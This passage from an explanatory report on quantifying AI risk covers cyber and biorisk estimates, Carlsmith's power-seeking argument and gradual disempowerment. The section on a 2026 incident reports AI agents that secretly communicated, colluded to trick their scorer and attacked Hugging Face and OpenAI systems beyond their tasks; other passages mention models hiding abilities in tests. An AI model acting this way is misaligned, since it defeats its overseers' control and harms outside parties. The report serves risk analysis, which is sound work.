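The cyber study applies the method to its nine scenarios at three levels of AI: none, the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. The estimates were higher still with the hypothetical AI. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, as the attacks on AISI's simulated networks show, so the hypothetical level may now be the better guide.

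To find what drives the increase, Murray and colleagues give each factor credit in proportion to the logarithm of its multiplier. In the hospital example, the probability of success would get 41% of the credit, the number of attempts 35%, the number of gangs 16% and the damage per attack 8%. Across the nine scenarios, no factor dominated. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which is a little surprising because the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks.

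These findings are weaker than they look, because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers compared the two methods on the scenario that both covered. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound, so halving each of the three quantities in the formula would cut the total to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in some cases by more than ten times.

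The language model may also explain why AI seemed to *reduce* the risk in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of the reason is that the model expected AI tools of the time to slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. The rest may be an accident of the arithmetic. For quantities, the researchers use a curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

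Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of £2 million and a range from £1 million to £15 million. The average, or expected damage, is £4 million because the range extends so far above the best guess. If the language model then raises the best guess to £2.5 million but narrows the range to between £1.5 million and £3.5 million, the expected damage falls by more than a third, to £2.5 million. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often narrowed the ranges in this way.

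They call their results tentative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the figures can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. The figures may not support comparisons between the nine scenarios, though, because the narrowing lowers some totals much more than others.

### Forecasts of a biological catastrophe

Experts can also estimate the risk of a whole pathway directly. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. It asked both groups to estimate the chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

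The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3%. FRI then asked for the chance if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, and the median rose to 1.5%. When the scenario also included safeguards, such as protections on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median fell to 0.4%. If the risk stayed the same every year, 0.3% would add up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% to about 14%.

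The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% is not purely the effect of AI. Someone who imagines a world in which AI has caught up with virologists may also imagine cheaper DNA and better laboratory equipment, which would raise the risk too. Isolating AI's contribution would require asking respondents to hold everything else fixed.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025, so 1.5% would be the relevant figure from the start. But the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had o3 and were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than people with only the internet. Experts who chose 1.5% because they assumed such a model would turn beginners into competent virologists should now lower their estimate, while those who were thinking of trained biologists have much less reason to change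 it.

Because each expert gave one number for the whole pathway, a reader cannot tell whether two experts disagree about the laboratory work or about how many people want to start an epidemic. But the experts could allow for routes that nobody had written down. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti that falls between the two approaches. One of his conditions is that AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. He estimates how much this would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. A condition like this is easier to compare with the result of a laboratory trial.

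### When the steps depend on each other

Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

0.5⁵ = 3.1%.

Now suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and succeed 10% of the time. Each step still works for half of the attackers who try it. But the probability of completing all five is

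0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%,

more than nine times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the skilled attackers, for whom five steps in a row are not very difficult.

The remedy is to ask for the probability of each step *given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones*. An attacker who has passed the first step is probably skilled, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, not 50%. For the third it is 89%, and for the fourth and fifth about 90%. Multiplying all five probabilities gives about 29.5% again. The questions in the cyber study take this form. The accuracy of the answers depends on how well the experts can imagine the attackers who remain at each step. An expert who pictures an average attacker every time will still end up close to 3%.

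A shared cause can also lower the risk. If an attacker has two alternative routes that are independent and each work half the time, at least one works 75% of the time. With the same mix of skilled and unskilled attackers, the figure falls to 59%, because the attackers who fail at one route tend to fail at the other. Ignoring this kind of shared cause therefore overstates the chance that at least one route works, although it understates the chance of completing a chain of steps.

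The four factors in the misuse formula can depend on each other too. If attacks become easier, more people will probably attempt them. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 10 gangs that succeed 2% of the time and one with 30 gangs that succeed 10% of the time. The averages are 20 gangs and 6%, the same as in the table's baseline column, where the damage came to £18 million. But averaging the damage across the two futures gives £24 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this link out.

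They also note that if testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, or if the AI hides them, its benchmark score will be too low, and every probability that depends on the score will be too low at the same time. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter once the models include it.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable that depends on the variables pointing to it. For the five-step attack, the network would have one variable for the attacker's skill, with an arrow to each step. If security staff see an intruder complete the first step, the probability that the intruder is skilled rises from 50% to 90%. The probability that the intruder completes the second step is then 82%.

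*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge when an AI system's risk has become intolerable. The variables, such as the quality of AI-written malware, would describe the AI, attackers and the wider world. Analysts would update the network as test results and incident reports came in.

The proposal includes a way to combine opinion with data by counting an expert's estimate as a certain number of imaginary observations. For example, an expert thinks that a type of fake email works 30% of the time, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 emails, of which 6 worked. A company then tests 10 real emails on its staff, and 6 work. The new estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. A more confident expert's opinion would get more weight, so moving the estimate would take more data.

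The two approaches overlap, since Murray and colleagues also calculate their results with a Bayesian network. Their network has few connections and gives the overall probability that an attack succeeds, but an analyst could not use it to work out what success at one step implies about another.

| | Scenario model | Larger Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Useful question | How much damage would this kind of attack do, and which step is hardest? | How does new evidence about one thing change the risk from several kinds of attack? |
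| Represents well | A definite sequence of steps, with a number of attackers and a cost | Shared causes, defences and evidence from different sources |
| Breaks when | The scenario is not typical, or its steps share a cause that nobody included | There are too many connections to estimate, or attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other |

The number of estimates grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also point out that the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. But a loop forms when a hospital improves its defences after an attack, the gangs change their methods, and the hospital responds again. An analyst can represent this by copying the variables for each month, but this requires many more estimates. The scenario models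 don't handle this well either, since they take defences as fixed.

For most purposes, it is probably best to start with a scenario model and add one or two shared causes, such as the attacker's skill. Jackson and colleagues themselves expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and used to answer narrow questions.

### Checking a model against events that have not happened

Nobody can compare a model of an unprecedented catastrophe with past cases, as an insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. The point of the model is to prevent the first case. Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop did not resolve this problem, but participants suggested several partial checks.

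One is to test a single part of the model. Murray and colleagues hope to publish the improvement they expect before a trial of whether AI helps novice hackers, and then compare it with the result. They also predict that once AI can do every task in BountyBench, ransomware gangs will carry out many more attacks in which they both encrypt and steal a company's data. Other people could check this, and if no such rise appeared, the estimates would need another look. A rise would be harder to interpret, because attackers' methods change for many reasons and AI keeps improving while the data come in.

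In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves, which shows which uncertainties matter most. In the hospital example, suppose there could be anywhere from 12 to 48 gangs with AI, while the damage per attack is almost certainly between £500,000 and £600,000. Varying the number of gangs moves the total from £29 million to £114 million, while varying the damage moves it only from £52 million to £62 million, so the next month of research should go into counting gangs. In the cyber study, no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so there was no obvious place to start. Sensitivity analysis also cannot reveal a missing pathway, because a pathway left out of the model has no input to change.

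Another check is to have several teams build different models of the same risk. Weather forecasters combine models this way, and the combined forecasts are often better than the separate ones. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on how options rank can matter more than agreement on amounts. Two models might estimate the annual damage from an attack at £20 million and £200 million, but if both show that offline copies of patient records would prevent more of it than staff training, the hospital knows to buy the copies first. The check works only if the teams are reasonably independent. If they all consult the same nine experts, their agreement adds very little evidence.

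### Language models as estimators

Few experts know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and a language model can produce thousands of estimates before a panel of experts could meet. There is some evidence that the estimates are sensible. In the tests that Murray and colleagues describe, a language model could tell hard hacking puzzles from easy ones, and its estimates changed in the right direction when the attacker became more capable or the defender stronger. The model's estimates also followed the same trend as those of one of two groups of human experts. Its estimates of uplift differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks that measure similar skills.

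Most of this is evidence that the estimates are consistent, and consistent estimates can still be wrong. In the cyber study, the language model was also sometimes inconsistent, estimating less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task even though the instructions said that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too. Its five simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did. They may have agreed because they were right, but all five were the same model with different instructions, so counting them as five opinions exaggerates how much is known.

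It is also circular to ask an AI how dangerous AI is. A language model learns what language models can do largely from text written before it was trained, so its estimates may lag behind the systems it is assessing. Jackson and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that more capable systems might recognise the purpose of the questions and skew their answers. An AI that hid its abilities in tests could also understate the risk from those abilities, and the two errors would reinforce each other. Comparing its estimates with another model's would help little if developers had trained both in similar ways.

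The circularity matters less when analysts can check a language model's estimates against an independent result. For example, a model could forecast the results of uplift trials before anyone publishes them, and analysts could trust it more on similar questions if it did well. They can't check an estimate of the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe this way, and the human experts have not been tested on it either. Until there is a better way to check them, language models seem most useful for estimating less important factors and for identifying which estimates a human panel should review.

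### False precision

The usual objection to these methods is that their numbers look more exact than they are. Multiplying guesses together produces another guess, which is harder to notice when a computer reports the result to three digits. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop similarly worried that detailed models can create a false sense of accuracy when there are too few data to support the detail.

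Reports often use a phrase like "significant uplift" instead of a number, to avoid looking exact. But one expert may use it for a 20% increase and another for a tenfold one, and they can agree on the wording of a report without discovering that they disagree about the risk. Nobody can show that the phrase was wrong, whereas someone who predicts ten times as much damage has to explain the error if the damage stays level. Whoever decides whether to release an AI system still has to judge how likely the harm is, even if the report leaves the probability out.

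As a compromise, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that assessors choose a broad band, such as a tenfold range, for both likelihood and severity. For rare events with almost no data, a band that broad accurately reflects what is known. But a risk can grow from £11 million to £90 million a year without leaving its band, while risks of £99 million and £101 million fall into different ones. The range also widens when assessors multiply several steps together. If each of five factors has a tenfold band, the highest possible product is 100,000 times the lowest.

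A better answer to the objection is to keep the numbers but report them with their ranges and assumptions. In the hospital example, if each factor is equally likely to be half or double its best guess, 14 of the 16 combinations give a total between £14 million and £228 million. An analyst could say that annual damage with AI would probably be between £10 million and £250 million, assuming the gangs have unrestricted access to the AI and the hospitals don't improve their defences.

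The comparison with the baseline may be more reliable than either total. If the analyst overestimates the number of gangs by a factor of two in both columns, both totals are twice what they should be, but AI still multiplies the damage by 3.2. This is a good reason to ask experts how much AI would *change* a factor, and to be more cautious about claims that depend on the absolute level, such as whether the risk is above a legal limit.

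## Loss of control and slow social harm, where there is no attacker

The misuse formula starts with the number of attackers, but there may be none when an AI system evades its overseers or citizens gradually lose their say in how their country is run. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended, with responsibility spread across many people and organisations.

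Loss of control also lacks a useful baseline. Ransom gangs attacked hospitals before they had AI, but no AI system can escape human control in a world without AI. Because the baseline risk is zero, all of the risk is uplift, and experts can't estimate by what factor AI multiplies it.

The baseline for a slow harm is what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Wages and elections would have changed anyway. Suppose workers' share of national income falls by eight percentage points in a country that adopts AI quickly and by three in a similar country that adopts it slowly. The five-point difference may understate the effect of AI, because the two countries trade with each other and competition from the first may have caused part of the fall in the second.

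Slow harms also lack a starting event. An event tree for a ransomware attack can begin when an employee opens an email, but nobody could name the day an electorate lost its influence.

Even without an attacker, losing control of an AI system could follow a definite sequence of steps, and Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote one out.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or hacking. He worries that such a system would seek power as a means to its goals, whatever those were. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a system like this might also try to stop people from undoing the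 harm it caused.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
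| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But he gives the third premise only 40%, because a system has to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, and developers can limit its abilities and monitor it. He leaves a 35% chance that no trillion-dollar disaster follows, largely because he expects smaller failures to come first and people to respond to them.

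Even a very costly disaster can also fall far short of a permanent loss of power, because a society can suffer enormous losses and still govern itself. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

Carlsmith made the 5% estimate in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, in a note that didn't say which premises had changed. When he tried low and high values for the premises for the original estimate, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

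Readers can update the table themselves. AI agents now carry out long attacks on simulated networks, and companies compete to build better ones. If the first two premises were certain, the product would be

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%.

That may be too generous to the first premise, since it is debatable whether current systems have all three properties. But Carlsmith chose 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems partly because researchers might have fifty years to work on the problem. If dangerous systems arrive decades earlier than he expected, researchers will have had less time, and the 40% should probably rise too. Updating one premise and leaving the others alone is therefore risky.

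### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the product of the probabilities. If the right probability for each of six premises is 90%, the conclusion's probability is 53%, but someone who cautiously gives each premise 70% gets 12%.

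People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If they are asked how likely humanity is to lose power permanently *after* AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, they may still picture a world much like today's.

In response to the objection, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. But he doesn't think people should stop dividing claims into parts. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he points out that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to go wrong.

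Eli, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* to Carlsmith's choice to list the steps needed for a catastrophe. An analyst could instead list the steps needed for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If this also takes six steps, and the same cautious person gives each of them 70%, the chance of reaching safety is 12% and the chance of not reaching it is 88%. Failing to reach safety is not quite the same as catastrophe, but the example shows how much the framing can matter. Anyone who gets such different answers from the two lists should find out why before relying on either.

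The opposite objection is that detail makes a story seem more likely than it is, as in the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. His picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern. Readers can overestimate the probability of each premise because the story is persuasive, or underestimate it because they are wary of high numbers, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

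The six premises also describe only one route. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound.

Suppose three routes lead to the same catastrophe, with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%. If no two of them can happen together, the probability of the catastrophe is 10%. If they are independent, it is 9.7%. If the two less likely routes occur only when the most likely one does, it is 5%.

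Adding routes can bias the total estimate upward. Someone who thinks of ten more routes and gives each 1%, because 0% feels rash, has added as much as ten percentage points without any evidence. Each route needs a pathway that is plausible by itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

Evidence about a chain like Carlsmith's usually bears on one or two of its links. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) groups the evidence under claims adapted from his premises, such as the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. An incident in July 2026 can be broken down the same way.

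In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how AI agents behaved while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The three carried out the investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, together with Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on tricking the program that scored their answers. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

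The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can plan and cooperate on a large scale without anyone telling them to. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

It is also evidence that AI systems may seek power as a means to another goal. To get a passing score, the agents went after data and access that nobody had given them. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. Carlsmith's argument depends on this kind of power-seeking, though it is about far more capable systems and far larger stakes.

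The incident is weaker evidence about how hard it is to build a safe system. OpenAI's training and isolation clearly failed, but that doesn't show that a better method would be much harder to find or use. Also, Carlsmith's premise about serious damage concerns deployed systems, whereas the main model in this incident was an internal one under test.

The incident did not show a lasting loss of control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026) says in a short summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Activity on the message board fell sharply as the agents' runs ended, but the investigators don't know why so many runs stopped when they did, so the decline isn't evidence that people had regained control. The intrusion into OpenAI's systems also continued after July 13, beyond the period the investigators examined. Their remit did not cover how far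 the breach went or how well the safeguards worked.

The findings have other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the terms of the inquiry. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI to analyse it. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have caught it. Wijk said the AI analysis was often influenced by the agents' reasoning.

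How much the incident should change an overall estimate depends on how surprising it would be in a world where people stay in control. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance of an eventual loss of control. The analyst thinks such an incident would be 90% likely by now if people will eventually lose control and 60% likely if they won't, since agents will probably cheat on tests either way. Bayes' rule then raises the estimate to only 14%. If the incident were just 20% likely when people stay in control, the estimate would rise to 33%.

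Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in her Planned Obsolescence post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She stressed that this was her personal view. She also wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her impression of how closely the incident resembled a takeover, not the probability that one will happen.

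A warning shot can also reduce the risk. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and notes that accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. OpenAI has slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring, and members of Congress have proposed independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. But these corrections could fail if AI improves faster than people can respond, if safe systems cost more than unsafe ones, or if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

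The success of this correction will depend partly on whether OpenAI fixes the cause, because blocking the channel the agents used would leave their willingness to cheat in place. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and to ask whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

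### Losing influence gradually

AI systems take power in Carlsmith's scenario, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might give it away through many decisions that each seem sensible.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, but also because economies and governments need people. Workers' pay has been around 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, governments and companies could prosper without keeping people satisfied. They compare this with states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can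 more easily ignore them.

The process might start with a company that replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so. Students then stop training as accountants, so other companies have little choice but to use AI too. As wages fall, the government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies, which use their wealth to lobby for looser rules. The government could tax them more and pay everyone an income. That would support people who had lost their jobs, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

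Every AI system in this scenario might do exactly what its owner wants. People might remain rich but have little influence over what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

An analyst can't estimate each of these harms separately and add them up, because they may make one another worse, as in Bales's scenario. For example, a country might cope with either mass unemployment or widespread disinformation but struggle with both at once, because it needs trustworthy information to agree on what to do about the unemployment.

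A very simple model shows where people disagree. Let D be the share of important decisions over which people have lost influence. Each year, existing losses lead to new ones at a rate r, and people reverse some of them at a rate c:

D next year = D × (1 + r − c)

Suppose D starts at 5% and r is 30%. After ten years, D reaches 31% if c is 10%, but falls to 3% if c is 35%. These figures are invented, but they show the outcome depends on whether people push back fast enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect c to shrink as D grows, because workers whom AI can replace gain little by striking, and an automated police force can stop protests early.

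### The case that people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects far more resistance than Kulveit and colleagues, who he says describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements, conflict and changes in how people think about AI. He makes the same complaint about a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses.

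Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. People who fear losing influence to AI could likewise organise long before they had lost much. In the simple model, c would rise early, while D was still small.

The objection is partly fair. People still have the leverage they would lose in this scenario, and they could use it to pass laws that are hard to undo. But Jedlička somewhat overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss taxes on AI, compulsory human oversight and stronger democratic institutions. They argue that such measures cost money, and that countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. People have held back from some technologies despite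 competition, including human cloning, but cloning people would have been far less profitable than AI could be.

Resistance would not necessarily make the future safe. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict. His argument is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but some of the alternatives could also be very harmful.

### What would count for or against a slow decline

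Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's role in courts and policymaking. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a whole society serves its members.

Many of these measures would also rise if things went well. For example, a hospital might let AI make most of its scheduling decisions because patients prefer shorter waits, and still be able to return to human schedulers whenever it wanted. Checking whether people can still change course is more informative.

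| What to observe | Evidence for a loss of influence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Household income and spending | Both shrink as a share of the economy as AI spreads | Both keep their share, through wages, ownership or public payments |
| Limits on the use of AI | Companies get them repealed or ignore them | They survive even though they cost money |
| Governments that depend on taxes from AI companies | They respond less to voters than before | They respond just as much |
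| Officials who use AI advice | They cannot explain it or overrule it | They regularly overrule it, and their decisions take effect |

None of these observations would settle the question on its own. Public payments could sustain household income for years while voters lost the ability to protect those payments. A government might also ignore its voters for reasons unrelated to AI.

Economic growth is particularly poor evidence for or against the theory, because Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment might look like prosperity. They may be right, but if prosperity and poverty both fit the theory, neither can test it. Supporters could make the theory easier to test by predicting what will happen and when. For example, they might predict that once AI does half of American office work, household spending will fall well below 70% of the economy within ten years. If it stayed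 near 70%, they would have to give up at least the economic part of their argument.

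## Measuring severity on a common scale

The estimates so far don't show which risk is largest. In the hospital example, AI raises the average damage by £39 million a year. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and Carlsmith's premises yield a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

The first figure is an increase measured in pounds, while the other two are total chances over different periods. Spread evenly over 49 years, Carlsmith's 5% is about 0.1% a year. That is lower than the figure for the epidemic, although the harm would be far greater.

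### What to settle before comparing

Both sides of a comparison have to cover the same period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, they think 12 months might suit companies' planning, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A one-year comparison would therefore make biological attacks look less important next to cyberattacks, which take less time.

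A measure of severity also depends on the population it covers. American nuclear rules limit individual risk for people within one mile of a plant and societal risk for people within 50 miles. For AI, the population may have to be the whole world, since companies sell their models globally.

Assumptions about safeguards can change an estimate severalfold. In the epidemic survey, adding safeguards to the scenario cut the median estimate from 1.5% to 0.4%. If someone compared the 1.5% with an estimate for cyberattacks that assumed good defences, the difference would mostly reflect the assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore require assessors to record the safeguards they assume, along with the time frame.

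The analyst also has to choose between total risk and uplift. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer uplift where a baseline exists, but they measure it as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The right baseline is less clear. If every company measures only the risk its model adds to that of the models its competitors are expected to release, they can all use their competitors' recklessness to excuse their own.

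Finally, a common scale needs a rule about which causes of harm count. Koessler and colleagues describe a rule that counts only harm directly from developing or using AI, which would exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to it. That rule would also exclude much of the harm from a gradual loss of influence before anyone had estimated it.

### Deaths, money and rights

Murray and colleagues measure cyberattacks in dollars, which works well within one category. Comparing categories usually means converting one kind of harm into another. Wisakanto and colleagues do this with six severity levels:

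| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

At the first three levels, one death counts the same as $10 million of damage. The $40 billion at level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since one of the paper's examples of a level 4 harm costs $500 billion. The rate also falls at level 6, perhaps because 500 million deaths at $10 million each would come to $5,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world.

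The scale also treats one death as equal to about 300 people losing their jobs for a year or more. It lists Brexit beside the Iraq War at level 4, although a majority of British voters chose Brexit. These are value judgements that data can't settle. Laws that define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or a sum of money rest on similar judgements, as do the severity scales in expert surveys.

An analyst can sometimes rank two risks without choosing an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, by working out which rates would change the ranking. Suppose one risk causes 2 deaths and $30 million of damage in an average year, and another causes 5 deaths and $5 million. The second causes 3 more deaths and $25 million less damage, so it is worse if a death counts for more than about $8.3 million. People who all value a death at $10 million or more can agree that the second risk is worse, even if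 they disagree about the exact figure.

Irreversible harm is harder to convert to a common scale. Level 6 has no upper limit, so it includes both a war that humanity could recover from and human extinction. If we count only deaths among people now alive, extinction is about 16 times as bad as the least severe harm in that level. Someone who also counts the people who would have lived later will think it is vastly worse. It makes sense to report a harm's reversibility separately from its size, so that readers can decide how much weight to give it.

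A scale based on deaths or money may miss a loss of rights. A government that ended elections without killing anyone or damaging the economy would score zero on both. Koessler and colleagues warn against neglecting harms such as discrimination just because they are hard to measure. One alternative to pricing such harms is to set stricter limits where people need more protection. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

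### Equal averages with different tails

As with the hospital's losses, two risks that share a unit can have equal averages but very different worst cases. Suppose one technology kills about 100 people a year in small accidents. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise does no harm. Its expected loss is also 100 deaths a year:

(1 / 10,000) × 1,000,000 = 100.

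Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, also called an exceedance curve, distinguishes risks by showing how often each causes harm of at least a given size. Safety engineers call the version for deaths an F/N diagram, because it plots the frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths.

| Deaths in one year | Chance with small accidents | Chance with the rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Nearly 100% | 0.01% |
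| At least 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.01% |
| At least 1 million | Practically zero | 0.01% |

The tail is the part of the curve that covers rare, very large harms. Here the second technology's risk is all in the tail.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that probabilities and outcomes alone aren't enough to determine which risk is worse. He adds a fourth question to Kaplan and Garrick's three, which is how the decision-maker feels about the outcomes. One way to express an answer is to raise the number of deaths to some power before averaging. With a power of 1, the two technologies are equally bad. With a power of 1.2, which gives extra weight to large disasters, the second is about six times as bad as the first. With a power of 0.7, it is about one-sixteenth as bad.

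Wall cites studies that put the exponent for losses between 0.5 and 0.8. But these studies measured how people actually choose, and a government that used the same exponents would give very little weight to catastrophes.

A government could reasonably prefer the small accidents if a million deaths at once would overwhelm its hospitals and food supply and cause further deaths that the estimate leaves out. It could also learn from the accidents and make the technology safer. It would know the accident rate fairly well, but nobody could check the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the second technology would be ten times as deadly as the first.

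Preferring the second technology is also defensible. Over a century, the first would kill about 10,000 people, while the second would have a 99% chance of killing nobody. Someone who trusts the estimate, and thinks a million deaths are exactly a million times as bad as one, has no reason to give extra weight to avoiding the unlikely catastrophe.

### The risk matrix

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a score, and managers deal first with the risks in the red or highest-scoring cells.

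Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this can put risks in the wrong order. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, where probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk with probability 0.51 and severity 0.51 is high on both, so it goes in the red cell. A risk with probability 0.49 and severity 0.99 is high on only one, so it goes in a yellow cell. But the expected losses are

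0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26 and 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.49.

The yellow risk is nearly twice as large as the red one.

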